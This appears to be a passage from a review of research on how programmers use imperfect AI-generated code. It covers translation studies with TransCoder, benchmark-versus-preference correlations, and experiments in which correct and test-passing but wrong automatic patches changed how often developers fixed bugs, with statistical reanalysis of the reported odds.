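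The 31 failed patches covered 27 issues, and METR found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues. So these maintainers hardly ever thought failing code was good enough to use unchanged. This doesn't contradict the 42% either, because the engineers at Microsoft valued failing code as something to repair. METR also asked how much progress each patch made towards one that could be merged, which is close to the question about effort, but it counted every patch that failed the tests as falling short on this measure too.

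Other evidence suggests that tests for large projects reject good code more often than that. OpenAI describes a SWE-bench Verified problem whose tests import a function with a particular name, even though solving the problem doesn't require one, so many valid solutions fail. In a later discussion of coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that developers write such tests to check one specific change, so the tests can be too strict for other solutions.

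*SWE-Cycle* (2026) had human reviewers examine 371 cases in which a language model acting as a judge disagreed with the test scripts. The reviewers agreed with the scripts in only 0.5% of them. This figure does not show how often tests are wrong, because the sample included only disagreements and some cases were about writing tests or setting up software. It does mean that some of the "failed" code in large benchmarks may be useful simply because it is correct.

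### Benchmark scores and programmers' votes

Several studies compare whole models instead of individual pieces of code. *Copilot Arena* (2025) ranks models by which of two suggestions programmers choose while they work. This ranking had a correlation of at most 0.1 with most of the benchmarks that use fixed problems, but 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, which also comes from people's votes. The comparison involved at most ten models, so a measured correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.6 and 0.7.

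*EDIT-Bench* (2025) tests models on edits that programmers requested in real work. Across 30 models, its scores had a correlation of 0.11 with the same Chatbot Arena ranking. The reported p-value of 0.01 is much too small for a correlation this weak across 30 models, so one of the two numbers is probably wrong.

Correlations between rankings can be low even if every programmer prefers working code to broken code. If one model passes 90% of its tests and another 92%, voters will rarely see a difference in correctness, so the ranking will depend on style. Dibia and colleagues compared individual functions, many of which were badly wrong, so correctness had more chance to influence the ratings.

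Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-IF*, looked for the missing ingredient in how well models follow instructions about things other than function, such as line length or the format of comments. They calculated a mixed score for 31 models:

α · IF + (1 − α) · Func

The score combines IF, the share of the instructions that a model follows, with Func, the share of problems it solves according to the tests. The weight on IF is α, which is between 0 and 1. For everyday programming tasks, the score correlated best with ratings based on more than 800,000 votes on coding answers when α was 0.4, or 0.7 if only the order of the models counts. On contest problems, Func alone correlated better with the ratings than IF alone.

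As with the combined metric, tests predict people's opinions better when mixed with another score. The result also has a similar weakness, because Zhong and colleagues picked the best weight after seeing the votes. The options included 0 and 1, so the best mixture could not have done worse than either score alone. They report a clear margin, but haven't tested the chosen weights on other models.

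### What programmers accept and how fast they work

Tool makers can also look at which suggestions people accept. Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Aware Corpus Construction and User-Perception-Aligned Metrics for Large-Language-Model Code Completion*, analysed more than ten thousand completions from an assistant at the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE. They argue that programmers read from left to right and care most about whether a suggestion starts correctly. They therefore score a suggestion by counting the characters that match the reference before the first difference, and this count can be divided by the reference's length.

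The faulty digit counter matches its reference for 65 of 185 characters, so it scores 0.35 on this measure, compared with 0.97 for edit similarity. Liu and colleagues report that their score agrees well with how often users accept suggestions. Some of that agreement is automatic, because their reference is the text the user finally confirmed. A suggestion accepted without edits therefore becomes its own reference and gets a perfect score.

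In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) compared models' test scores with the behaviour of Copilot users in randomised experiments. Their benchmark removes several lines from HumanEval solutions and tests the model's replacement. Users did not reliably accept and keep more code from candidate models with better scores, and the rank correlations between test scores and user behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.36.

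For another of their scores, a language model judges suggestions in light of how a programmer reacted to an earlier suggestion in the same place. Programmers tended to dismiss fewer suggestions from candidates that did well on this score, with correlations of −0.71 and −0.45 in the project's two phases. Each phase had at most ten experiments, and none of these correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

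Accepting a suggestion reflects a programmer's opinion of it, and Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *The RealHumanEval* that this opinion can differ from the suggestion's effect on the work. They had 243 people, most of them computer science students, solve programming tasks for 35 minutes with one of seven models or with none. Without a model, a task took 400 seconds on average.

| Model | Change in time per task | Completions accepted | Helpfulness of completions (1–10) |
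|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 5.1 |

The times combine results from people who used completions and people who used a chat version of the same model. Participants liked CodeLlama-34b least, although those who used it worked faster than those who used the smaller CodeLlama-7b. Only GPT-3.5 saved a statistically significant amount of time compared with no model, so the order of the two CodeLlama models is less certain than it looks in the table.

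More than half of the participants' comments about CodeLlama-34b's completions said that the model lacked context, for instance because it suggested code in the wrong programming language. Its chat answers also took about ten seconds to arrive, twice as long as those of the other models. The participants' complaints about the model had little to do with code that was almost correct.

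## Translating programs with a model that makes mistakes

In the Ratchet survey and the Microsoft experiment, the programmers who rated wrong code could see a correct solution next to it. Programmers rarely have one at work. Translation is a partial exception, because a company that wants to move a Java program to Python already has a correct version in Java.

Two IBM studies looked at program translation using TransCoder, a 2020 model that translates between C++, Java and Python. The first asked engineers whether they would want a faulty translation, and the second measured whether having one improved their work. When TransCoder's developers tested it on translating Java to Python, its first choice was correct only 35% of the time.

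### What the engineers said they wanted

In *Perfection Not Required?*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2021) interviewed 11 software engineers from their own company for an hour each. None had previously come across an AI system that writes code. The engineers first talked about their experience of modernising old software, then explored a prototype that showed a Java function beside its Python translation. A second version marked low-confidence parts of the translation in red, and a third offered alternative translations for some of these parts.

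The researchers deliberately picked an imperfect translation and warned participants that it might be imperfect. A logic error in a loop made the function return wrong values, and an error message had an extra space. Several participants found a mistake without being asked to look for one. One noticed the extra space, and two found the logic error by comparing the alternatives.

Many of the engineers wanted the tool despite its mistakes. They thought that correcting a translation would be less work than typing everything from scratch, and one would take "a head start of any sort". Another pointed out that a tool can save time on a large program even if it handles only part of it. The engineers planned to review and test the model's code, as their teams already do with code from colleagues, so most did not feel they had to understand how the model worked.

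They also had reservations. The engineer who wanted a head start would rather do the work alone if the translation was "egregiously wrong". Another expected small mistakes to become annoying if they kept interrupting the main task. A third thought some people would be happy with a tool that was 10% effective and others would never be satisfied. The red marks confused several participants, who could not see why the model was unsure about a bracket or a quotation mark. One asked for automatically generated unit tests to show where the translation was wrong and build trust where it was right.

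This approval is narrow. The engineer who preferred correcting to rewriting was talking about "little distortions, like extra spaces", and another found the tool worthwhile if its only problems were small ones. Neither was describing a loop that returns wrong values. Weisz and colleagues don't say how many of the 11 participants wanted imperfect output. No participant had to finish a translation, and at least three of the researchers attended each interview, which may have encouraged politeness.

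### The experiment

For the second study, reported in *Better Together?* (2022), Weisz, Muller and colleagues recruited 32 people who work with code at the company, all with more than a year's experience of both Java and Python. Each person translated two data structures from Java to Python, one with the model's output and one without. One was a trie, which stores words so that those with the same beginning share a path, and the other was a priority queue, which returns the most urgent item first. The researchers balanced the order of the tasks and which data structure came with the model's output.

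Participants had 30 minutes per task, which was deliberately too short to finish. Half received one translation and half received five. In each half, some got TransCoder's normal output and others got worse output, which the researchers produced by making the model skip its most likely tokens. The researchers told participants that the Java was correct and the translations might contain errors.

To score a file, the researchers repaired it with as few changes as possible until it passed all their unit tests, then classified the changes. They counted mistranslated statements, leftovers of Java, irrelevant code, missing code and missing documentation:

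error rate = number of errors / lines of code

They also calculated the share of methods (functions that belong to a class) that worked without repair. For example, a file with 60 lines, 18 errors and 7 working methods out of 12 would have an error rate of 0.30, and 58% of its methods would be correct.

| Code from | Error rate | Correct methods |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers alone | 0.63 | 31.4% |
| Model alone | 0.37 | 47.1% |
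| Engineers with the model | 0.31 | 50.9% |

With the model's help, the engineers' error rate fell by about half, from 0.63 to 0.31, and their share of correct methods rose by 62%. (The paper gives both 31.4% and 34.1% as the share for engineers alone, but only 31.4% fits the reported gain.) Most of the improvement came from the model. An engineer who submitted an average model translation unchanged would have had an error rate of 0.37, which accounts for about four fifths of the drop.

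The kinds of errors changed as well. The paper's percentages imply that missing code and documentation fell from about 275 errors to 71, while mistranslated statements rose from about 112 to 281. Part of this rise is probably because the files were more complete and so had more lines that could be mistranslated. But the engineers also left many of the model's mistakes in place. Much of the drop in the error rate therefore came from having less missing code, which matters because nobody in the experiment had time to finish.

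According to the paper's results section, 17 of 32 participants (53%) improved on the model's translations, though its conclusion gives the figure as 59%. These engineers achieved a lower error rate than the best translation they had received. Six others ended up within the range of their translations, and nine did worse than all of theirs. The improvements averaged 0.11 and the deteriorations 0.04, so the group made a small net improvement, but not in the share of correct methods. Recent practice with Python was the only significant predictor of success. Many participants never ran their code, though doing so would have revealed many of the errors.

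### Workload and two engineers who gave up

After each task, participants rated their workload from 1 to 20 on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Average ratings were lower with the model than without it for mental demand (12.2 vs. 12.6), effort (10.9 vs. 12.1) and frustration (7.0 vs. 8.6), but none of these differences was statistically significant.

Participants answered more favourably when the researchers asked directly about the translations. On scales from −3 to 3, they rated the translations' effect on both ease and speed at 1.34 on average. The experiment can't confirm the gain in speed because everyone had the same 30 minutes. Weisz and colleagues suspect that searching for errors took up some of the time participants saved on typing.

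More translations made the work harder. People with five translations reported more frustration than people with one (9.1 vs. 4.9) and more mental demand (14.1 vs. 10.4), and their code was no better. Nine of the 16 participants said five were too many.

Two participants gave up when they had to work without the model. One had written nothing after 17 minutes and the other only five lines after 13, and both blamed their weak knowledge of Python. When given a single translation from the model to start from, both produced code with fewer errors than the model's. One read the translation closely and corrected it, and the other began by writing tests. The researchers left the two abandoned attempts out of the comparison, so the averages don't reflect what may have been the model's greatest benefit. Two cases can't show how common this is, but they are consistent with the idea that people can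 often recognise correct Python that they could not have written from memory.

### From writing to reviewing

An engineer who translates a Java method alone has to work out what it does, remember how to write that in Python, type the code and test it. An engineer who starts from a model's translation can skip most of the remembering and typing, but must still decide whether each line does the same as the Java and change it if not. Participants compared this to proofreading and to fixing old, buggy code. One engineer chose the best of five translations and checked it line by line against the Java, from top to bottom. Another copied one method at a time and tested it before moving on.

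The Java program makes this kind of review much easier. Suppose the shop's delivery rule is written in Java as `return total >= 50;` and the model translates it as `return total > 50`. Free delivery above 50 euros is a plausible rule, so a reviewer who sees only the Python has no reason to object, but one who compares the two lines can notice the missing equals sign without knowing anything about the shop. One participant in the experiment found errors like this, such as `size - 1` turning into `size`, and warned that people who skim the code might miss them.

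Programmers can also run the source. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Debugging of Auto-Translated Code Using Differential Testing*, describe a tool that generates many inputs and runs both programs on each. An input x passes if

S(x) = T(x)

where S is the output of the source program and T that of the translation. Lines that run mostly when the outputs differ are likely to contain the error. Nobody has to write down the expected results, because the source supplies them. Fix C for the delivery bug, `total > 49`, passed all three unit tests, but comparing it with a correct program on an order of 49.50 would expose it.

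On translations from Python to C++, the tool reduced the number of lines to inspect by 71% on average. Two of the researchers rated its hints 3.18 out of 5 for helpfulness, where 3 meant the marked lines were closely related to the error and 5 meant they contained it. So a programmer sometimes still has to look beyond the marked lines.

For some programs, a computer can check every possible input. *IRONPROOF* (2026) describes a system that translates COBOL, an old language that many banks still use, into Python. A solver, a program for deciding logical formulas, then either proves that the translation is equivalent to a formal representation of the COBOL or finds an input for which the two differ. If that representation is inaccurate, a translation can pass the proof and still behave differently from the original program.

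### When the source is not enough

A source program helps only readers who understand it and have time to use it. Wu and colleagues gave five developers a faulty C++ translation of fewer than 50 lines and the Python original. The developers spent an average of 17 minutes just understanding the code, and none of them repaired it within half an hour. One developer who revised it line by line needed 34 minutes.

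One engineer in the 2021 interviews wanted translations for colleagues who know Python but not Java. These colleagues would have the Java source but couldn't read it to check the translation. Even people who know both languages may neglect the source, and one participant in the experiment looked at the translations much more often than at the Java code.

Some translated lines also look equivalent to the original but behave differently. *AlphaTrans* (2024), which describes a system for translating whole Java projects into Python, gives the example of a line that sets the month to 0. In Java's calendar this means January, but in Python January is 1. A line-by-line comparison would miss the error, but running the two programs would reveal it if a test reaches the line. The original projects' tests did not reach 43% of the methods. Two developers repaired the system's partial translations of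 four projects, taking between 5.5 and 34 hours per project to make the tests pass.

Reviewers may also not need the source to find most errors. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), a study of ordinary language, evaluators found about 98% of the errors without seeing the original text. They missed omissions and plausible substitutions, such as a mountain ridge described as "incredible" instead of "steep". Many of TransCoder's errors were just as easy to spot without the Java, including calls to functions that did not exist. If code resembles ordinary language in this way, reviewers need the source for only a small share of the errors, but these are the ones they are most likely to miss.

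That share has probably grown as models have improved. In *COBOL-Coder* (2026), GPT-4o's translations from COBOL to Java passed all the tests for 85% of short programs, but its translations from Java to COBOL did so for only 2%. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques* (2026), Fan, Jiang and colleagues found that the main remaining problems are logical errors and static semantic errors, such as a value of the wrong type. A compiler can catch many static semantic errors, but to catch a logical error, somebody has to know what the program should do.

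### Tasks without a source program

Weisz and colleagues warned in 2021 that their findings might not apply beyond code translation. Most requests for code start with a description, and descriptions leave out details. For example, "Make delivery free for large orders" doesn't specify whether a 50-euro order counts as large. The reviewer has to decide what the program should do and check whether the code does it, and may accept a plausible suggestion without having thought about what the program should do.

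Experiments in which programmers had no source program to translate have produced less encouraging results. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on the change from producing work to evaluating it, describes an experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues on GitHub Copilot. Participants failed to complete their tasks more often with Copilot than with ordinary autocompletion, and were no faster when they succeeded. Checking the generated code took up much of their time and often led to unsuccessful debugging. Xu and colleagues, whom the second IBM paper cites, tested a model that turns English into Python and detected no difference in speed or correctness.

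These experiments also differed from IBM's in their models, tasks and participants, so the missing source program may not explain the results. A direct test would give two groups the same faulty code, but show one group the original program and the other only a description.

Programmers also have something like a source in other work meant to preserve what a program does. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39 migrations, which are internal changes to existing software. Three developers submitted 595 changes, 74% of them generated by a language model, and estimated that they had saved half the time. The study had no control group, so this estimate is the developers' opinion about speed, like the ratings in the IBM experiment. Google's engineers review such changes like any other code and add missing tests, according to *How is Google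 using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025).

Bug fixing is a harder case because the old program is wrong for at least one input. Comparing fix B, `total == 50`, with the buggy line would show that an order of 80 euros no longer gets free delivery, which is a useful warning. But the comparison can't show whether an order of exactly 50 euros should get free delivery, because a correct fix has to give a different result from the old code for that order.

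## Debugging with correct and incorrect automatic patches

To judge a bug fix, programmers have only the project's tests and their own understanding of the code, whereas they can compare a translation with the original program. Many wrong patches pass the tests. Since 2014, several research groups have given programmers automatic patches, including wrong ones, and counted how many bugs the programmers fixed. Where a direct comparison is possible, bad patches lowered the success rate by about 10 to 18 percentage points, and good patches raised it by more. Participants liked having patches even when many participants submitted a wrong fix.

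### Better and worse patches for the same bugs

For *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), Tao, Kim and colleagues asked 95 people to fix five real bugs in Java programs. The participants were 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 people from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each bug, the researchers had two patches that passed the project's tests, taken from the repair tools GenProg and PAR. In an earlier survey, 85 developers and students had ranked these patches by acceptability. The researchers called the higher-ranked patch for each bug "high-quality" and the other "low-quality". One low-quality patch prevented a crash in a loop by deleting everything inside the loop.

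For each bug, a participant received either one of the patches or only the name of the buggy method. The instructions warned that the patches might be wrong. Three people judged each submitted fix and counted it as correct if it passed the tests and behaved the same way as the developers' own fix.

| Aid | Fixes submitted | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality patch | 116 | 71% | 14.7 minutes |
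| Name of the buggy method | 109 | 48% | 17.3 minutes |
| Low-quality patch | 112 | 33% | 16.3 minutes |

After adjustment for the bug, the type of participant and experience with Java, a high-quality patch multiplied the odds of a correct fix (the number of correct fixes divided by the number of incorrect ones) by 3.5. A low-quality patch cut the odds by about 42%, but this drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Neither kind of patch had a significant effect on time. Low-quality patches therefore don't seem to have slowed people down, but they may have left more of them with a wrong fix.

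The percentages leave out people who gave up, so if a bad patch made someone abandon a bug, the table doesn't count that as a failure. The engineers and the Mechanical Turk participants worked online, could skip any bug, and submitted fixes for only 121 of their 255 tasks.

How much a good patch helped depended on the bug. The hardest bug was a missing condition five lines above the line that crashed. Fixes from people with the high-quality patch were correct 70% of the time, and nobody else repaired the bug. The easiest bug needed a routine check for a missing value, and people who knew only the method's name did best on it.

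Participants rated the high-quality patches as significantly more helpful than the low-quality ones, and this ranking matched the outcomes. Of the people who received low-quality patches, one called the patch confusing, while another thought that patches could suggest ideas "even if the patch isn't always correct on its own". The Ratchet participants said something similar about wrong fixes, but here people with low-quality patches repaired fewer bugs than people who had only a method name.

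### Five patches, one of them correct

Repair tools often produce several patches that pass the tests, so somebody has to choose one. Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, gave 12 doctoral students at MIT two bugs in C programs. Half of the students were told which line contained the bug. The other half received five patches from the repair tool Prophet. All five changed that line and passed the tests, but only one was correct. The students knew that a patch could pass the tests and still be wrong, but they didn't know that the set included a correct one.

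Students with patches and students without them submitted roughly the same number of correct fixes and took about the same time. The students with patches submitted 12 fixes, of which seven were unchanged copies of a patch, one was a modified patch and four were their own work. Few of the copied patches were correct.

Screen recordings suggest why. One of the bugs was in a PHP function that compares parts of two strings. An `if` block shortened the comparison when it shouldn't, and the developers had repaired the bug by deleting the block. Prophet got the same result by changing the block's condition:

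`if ((len > s1_len - offset) && !(1))`

The correct patch for the PHP bug disabled a whole block of code with the condition `!(1)`, which is always false in C. A wrong patch had `!((ht == 4))` in the same place, and one student searched the whole file for `ht` to find out what it did. The students spent only about 3% of their time on patches that disabled a whole block. They preferred small changes, which is usually sensible, but here it led them away from the correct repair.

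The students spent 21% of their time on the patches, and most of the rest on the buggy code, the tests and the background information. They compared patches by opening files side by side or switching between them. In five of the 12 cases, they picked a patch that passed the tests, then made no further changes.

The design also limited how much the patches could help. The comparison group already knew which line was faulty, so the patches could only add ideas for how to change it, and four out of five ideas were wrong. Recognising the correct one took much the same understanding of the program as writing the fix. With only 12 attempts per group, even nine successes against three would barely be statistically significant, so Cambronero and colleagues could have missed a sizeable benefit or harm.

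### Ruling out patches with yes-or-no questions

In *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (2021), Liang, Ji and colleagues suspected that wrong patches could help programmers understand a bug if a tool made the patches easier to review. This mattered because when they pooled the output of 13 repair tools, they got correct patches for 76 bugs in Defects4J, compared with 34 for the best single tool, but also many more wrong patches.

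The tool InPaFer asks yes-or-no questions about the program, such as whether a method should change, whether a line should run during the failing test, or whether a variable should have a particular value. After each response, it removes the patches that contradict the answer. For a bug in a variance calculation, some wrong patches made the failing test pass by setting the result to zero. A programmer can remove all of these patches at once by answering that the line with the zero should not run.

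In the main experiment, 30 computer science students had up to 30 minutes for each of four bugs. Ten people worked on each bug without patches, ten with the full set of patches and ten with InPaFer. The last three columns show how many of the ten people in each group repaired the bug.

| Bug | Patches | Of which correct | No patches | Unfiltered patches | InPaFer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
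| 2 | 48 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 24 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Students using InPaFer repaired the bug in 39 of 40 sessions, compared with 28 for students given unfiltered patches and 24 for those given none. They were also about a quarter faster than either other group.

For bugs 3 and 4, every patch was wrong. Students repaired these bugs in 15 of 20 sessions without patches, 13 with unfiltered patches and 19 with InPaFer. Unfiltered patches raised the number of successes for bug 3 from five to eight. These patches contained part of the correct code, and one student said they had revealed which method to call. For bug 4, the patches contained meaningless code, and successes fell from ten to five.

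It is less clear how much of InPaFer's benefit came from the wrong patches. In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues compared the tool with a ranked list of suspicious lines. For bugs 3 and 4, the faulty line was first or second on the list. People repaired these bugs in 17 of 20 sessions with the list and in 19 with InPaFer, and the time they took did not differ significantly. So knowing where to look may account for most of the gain on these bugs. InPaFer also shows which lines run differently after a patch, but no group had this display without the patches, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

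In 16 of the 40 InPaFer sessions of the main experiment, participants mentioned that filtering had helped them understand the bug. One of them began with no idea about bug 2, answered a few questions and then wrote the fix unaided. This comment describes how the patches helped, unlike a general rating of helpfulness, and is consistent with the outcome.

A later tool, iFix, displays the values that variables take under each patch. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Why It's Correct*, illustrate the need for it with a bug in a statistics library. The program multiplied 2,250,000 by 3,001, which gives a number too large for Java's ordinary integer type. The result became negative, and a later step tried to take its square root. A repair tool produced 33 patches that passed the tests, many of which simply replaced the formula with a different one. In iFix's table, a programmer can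 see the negative number in the original program and conclude that only the type of the variable has to change. (The paper marks one patch as correct, although another differs from it only by the word `final`, which has no effect on the result.)

In an experiment with 28 participants, iFix raised the success rate by 40% compared with inspecting patches by hand and by 8% compared with InPaFer. It also cut the time by 36% and 33%, respectively, and raised confidence in the final patch by 50% and 20%. The confidence figures are averages, so they don't show whether people became more confident about the correct patches than about the wrong ones.

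### Correct and deceptive suggestions in 160 sessions

Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024) ran the most informative experiment on wrong patches, reported in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* They called a suggestion correct if it implemented the intended behaviour, and deceptive if it passed all of the project's tests without implementing that behaviour. These definitions separate correctness from readability and style, whereas the acceptability rankings in the 2014 experiment combined all three.

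The researchers started with the 395 bugs in Defects4J. Three repair tools, Recoder, SimFix and TBar, had produced suggestions for 119 of them, but both correct and deceptive ones for only 15. From these they chose nine bugs, each of which they expected to take one to 30 minutes to fix. Typical faults were a missing check for an empty value, a wrong variable in a method call and a missing `return`.

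The participants were 40 graduate students and senior undergraduates, with a median of six years of programming experience but less than two years of Java. Each worked on four bugs, spending about 30 minutes on each. They had no suggestion for one bug, the original developer's fix for another, a correct suggestion from a tool for a third and a deceptive suggestion for the fourth. The researchers randomised the choice of bugs, the order and the kind of suggestion for each bug. They did not tell participants where a suggestion came from or whether it was correct, but warned them that a program can pass all its tests and still have the bug.

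To judge the submitted fixes, the researchers first looked for exact copies of the known correct and deceptive suggestions. They ran the project's tests on the rest, then ran a larger set of generated tests, and examined the remaining six fixes by hand.

| Suggestion | Correct fix | Wrong fix that passes the tests | Fix that fails a test | No fix | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 24.9 minutes |
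| Deceptive | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 | 23.5 minutes |
| Correct, from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 19.6 minutes |
| Developer's fix | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 16.6 minutes |

(The 160 sessions give 169 results because the tool's correct suggestion for one bug was identical to the developer's. Nine sessions therefore count in both groups.)

With a correct suggestion from either source, 93% of attempts ended in a correct fix. The rate was 37.5% with no suggestion and 20% with a deceptive one. The drop from 37.5% to 20% is only weak evidence of harm (p = 0.08), but the number of wrong fixes that passed the tests rose from six to 27, an increase far too large to be chance.

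The deceptive suggestions mostly changed how people failed. Without a suggestion, 25 attempts did not repair the bug. Of these, 19 failed obviously, because the participant submitted nothing or the fix failed a test. The other six (24%) passed the tests even though the bug remained. With a deceptive suggestion, 32 attempts failed, and 27 of them (84%) passed the tests. In a real project, a team would know that a bug was still open after an obvious failure, but might close the report if an incorrect fix passed the tests.

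Correct suggestions saved time compared with no suggestion. The difference between deceptive suggestions and no suggestion was 1.4 minutes, which was far from significant. The researchers report that people with correct suggestions also tended to be faster than people with deceptive ones, but this difference is significant only for the developer's fixes (p = 0.001), not for the tools' correct suggestions (p = 0.10).

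In their written explanations, participants failed to show that they understood the bug in 30 of the 40 sessions with a deceptive suggestion, compared with 27 of the 89 with a correct one. This difference is partly to be expected, because a correct fix shows what the problem was, while a deceptive one points to the wrong cause. But participants who did not understand the bug submitted the suggestion about equally often in both cases, 20 times out of 27 when it was correct and 23 out of 30 when it was deceptive, so whether their fix worked depended on whether the suggestion was correct.

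### What the odds mean

Eladawy and colleagues report that a correct suggestion from a tool increased the odds of success by 14,000% and that a deceptive one decreased them by 65%. These numbers are easy to misread. If a person succeeds with probability p, the odds are

o = p / (1 − p)

A suggestion that multiplies the odds by r gives a new probability of

p′ = r·o / (1 + r·o)

Suppose a programmer would fix half of all bugs unaided. The odds are then 1. A deceptive suggestion multiplies them by 0.35, which gives 0.35 / 1.35, or about 26%. A correct suggestion multiplies them by about 140, which gives 140 / 141, or about 99%. The same multipliers have different effects for easier and harder bugs:

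| Success without a suggestion | With a deceptive suggestion | With a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 97% |
| 37.5% | 17% | 99% |
| 50% | 26% | 99% |
| 80% | 58% | more than 99% |

The observed success rate fell from 37.5% to 20%, a relative drop of 47%. The 65% figure is the reduction in the odds of success, but the paper describes it as a reduction in the probability of a correct patch, and Wang and colleagues repeat it as a fall in the success rate. Similarly, a correct suggestion can't make someone 140 times more likely to succeed if that person already succeeds more than a third of the time.

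The multiplier of 140 is also very uncertain, because only one of the 45 attempts with a correct tool suggestion failed. The raw odds of success are 44 to 1. A second failure would have roughly halved them, to 43 to 2, and no failures would have made them infinite. The researchers' statistical model allows for differences between participants and between bugs, but its estimate still depends on that single failure.

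The published figures are enough to estimate the range. The model works with the logarithm of the odds ratio, which it puts at 4.94 with a p-value of 0.00018. If this p-value comes from the usual test, the estimate is about 3.75 times its standard error, so the standard error is about 1.32. The 95% confidence interval is then

4.94 ± 1.96 × 1.32 = 2.35 to 7.53

Converted back to odds, the estimated range means that correct suggestions multiply the odds of success by between about 11 and about 1,850. This would raise a 50% chance of success to between 91% and 99.9%. The size of the multiplier is therefore uncertain, but correct suggestions almost certainly helped a great deal.

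For deceptive suggestions, the same calculation gives a multiplier between about 0.11 and 1.14. A programmer with a 50% chance of a correct fix would then have a chance between 10% and 53%. The data are therefore compatible with both a severe loss of correct fixes and no loss.

Whether a tool helps overall depends on how often its suggestions are correct. In this experiment, people with a tool's suggestion produced more correct fixes than people without one, even though half of the suggestions were deceptive. Based on the raw success rates, people would produce as many correct fixes with a tool as without one if about 22% of its suggestions were correct. But about 78% would have to be correct for the tool not to add wrong fixes that pass the tests. Between 22% and 78%, a tool would increase both correct fixes and wrong fixes that pass the tests.

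### Opinions about deceptive suggestions

After each task, participants rated the suggestion's quality from 0 to 10. The tools' correct suggestions averaged 8.75, the developers' fixes 8.17 and the deceptive suggestions 6.05, so participants did notice a difference. One suspected that a patch treated "symptoms rather than disease", and another wasn't sure whether it had fixed the bug. Yet two thirds of the attempts with a deceptive suggestion ended in a wrong fix that passed the tests. Participants had half an hour per bug and no way to mark a fix as doubtful, so someone with no better idea might reasonably have submitted a patch they had doubts about.

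At the end, participants rated how likely they would be to use a tool that made suggestions like these, and the average was 9 out of 10. Asked about their overall experience, 47.5% said the suggestions had helped them fix the bugs, and 42.5% said the suggestions had helped them find the bugs but not directly fix them. Only one person chose "they confused me".

This enthusiasm is weak evidence of how participants judged wrong suggestions, because each had received two correct suggestions and one deceptive one, and nobody had told them which was which. It would be fairer to ask them after the researchers had revealed which suggestion was deceptive.

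The researchers found no significant relationship between how long participants had programmed and how many correct fixes they submitted, how fast they worked, how they responded to the suggestions or how they rated deceptive ones. However, all the participants were students, and only 40 attempts involved a deceptive suggestion. If these attempts had been split equally between novices and experienced programmers, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 38 percentage points, such as 49% against 87%. They could easily have missed a moderate advantage for experienced programmers.

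### Why the studies disagree about harm

The reports give very different impressions. One warns that deceptive suggestions cut the odds of success by 65%, while another concludes that a tool can be useful even if every patch is wrong. In percentage points, the measured losses are closer together:

| Experiment | Comparison group had | Success without patches | Success with bad patches | Difference |
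|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Tests and the method's name | 48% | 33% | −15 points |
| Liang and colleagues, bugs 3 and 4, unfiltered | Tests and a debugger | 75% | 65% | −10 points |
| Eladawy and colleagues | Tests | 37.5% | 20% | −17.5 points |

These differences are too uncertain to rank. For example, for the 20 sessions per group on bugs 3 and 4, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 38 points to a gain of 18, even assuming all the sessions were independent.

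The percentages also measure slightly different things, because the 2014 experiment counted only submitted fixes. Counted the same way, success in the 2024 experiment would fall from 60% (15 of 25) to 22% (8 of 37), a loss of 38 points instead of 17.5. The loss is larger because many people without a suggestion submitted nothing, and excluding them raises that group's success rate.

The remaining gap between 15 and 38 points may come from how the researchers chose the bad patches. Tao and colleagues used patches that other people had ranked as less acceptable, so some, such as the one that emptied the loop, were probably easy to distrust. The suggestions in the 2024 experiment only had to be wrong and pass the tests, and many looked good enough to submit. The 2014 set may have had more patches like fix D in the free-delivery example, and the 2024 set more like fix C.

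The MIT students in the comparison group, who worked without patches, already had the exact line of the bug, so they had less to gain from a patch. Cambronero and colleagues note that the high-quality patches in the 2014 experiment were correct for three of the five bugs, and each participant received only one patch per bug. Their own participants had to find one correct patch among five, so it isn't surprising that they gained less.

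The choice of bugs can reverse the result. Liang and colleagues would have found that wrong patches help if they had tested only bug 3, and that wrong patches halve the success rate if they had tested only bug 4. No experiment here used more than nine bugs, and adding participants would not make up for having so few.

*Program Repair* found a similar mixture of benefit and harm. Its 20 participants worked on 160 repair tasks involving eight bugs, with or without reports from three repair tools. The reports increased the number of bugs they fixed correctly but reduced the correctness of their patches. Participants spent more time when the report contained a wrong patch, but it still easily misled them. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, deceptive suggestions did not affect speed.

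### Patches from language models

No published experiment appears to have repeated the 2024 design with patches from a current language model, but language models still produce deceptive patches, as older repair tools did. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) reports a manual check of 31 patches that GPT-4o produced for crashes in an operating system's kernel. All 31 prevented the crash. The researchers judged ten plausibly correct and 14 wrong. They called the other seven helpful because these changed the right functions without properly addressing the cause. A tool with about a third of its patches correct falls between the two break-even points above. If programmers behaved like the participants in 2024, such a tool would help them repair more bugs but also lead them to accept more wrong fixes.

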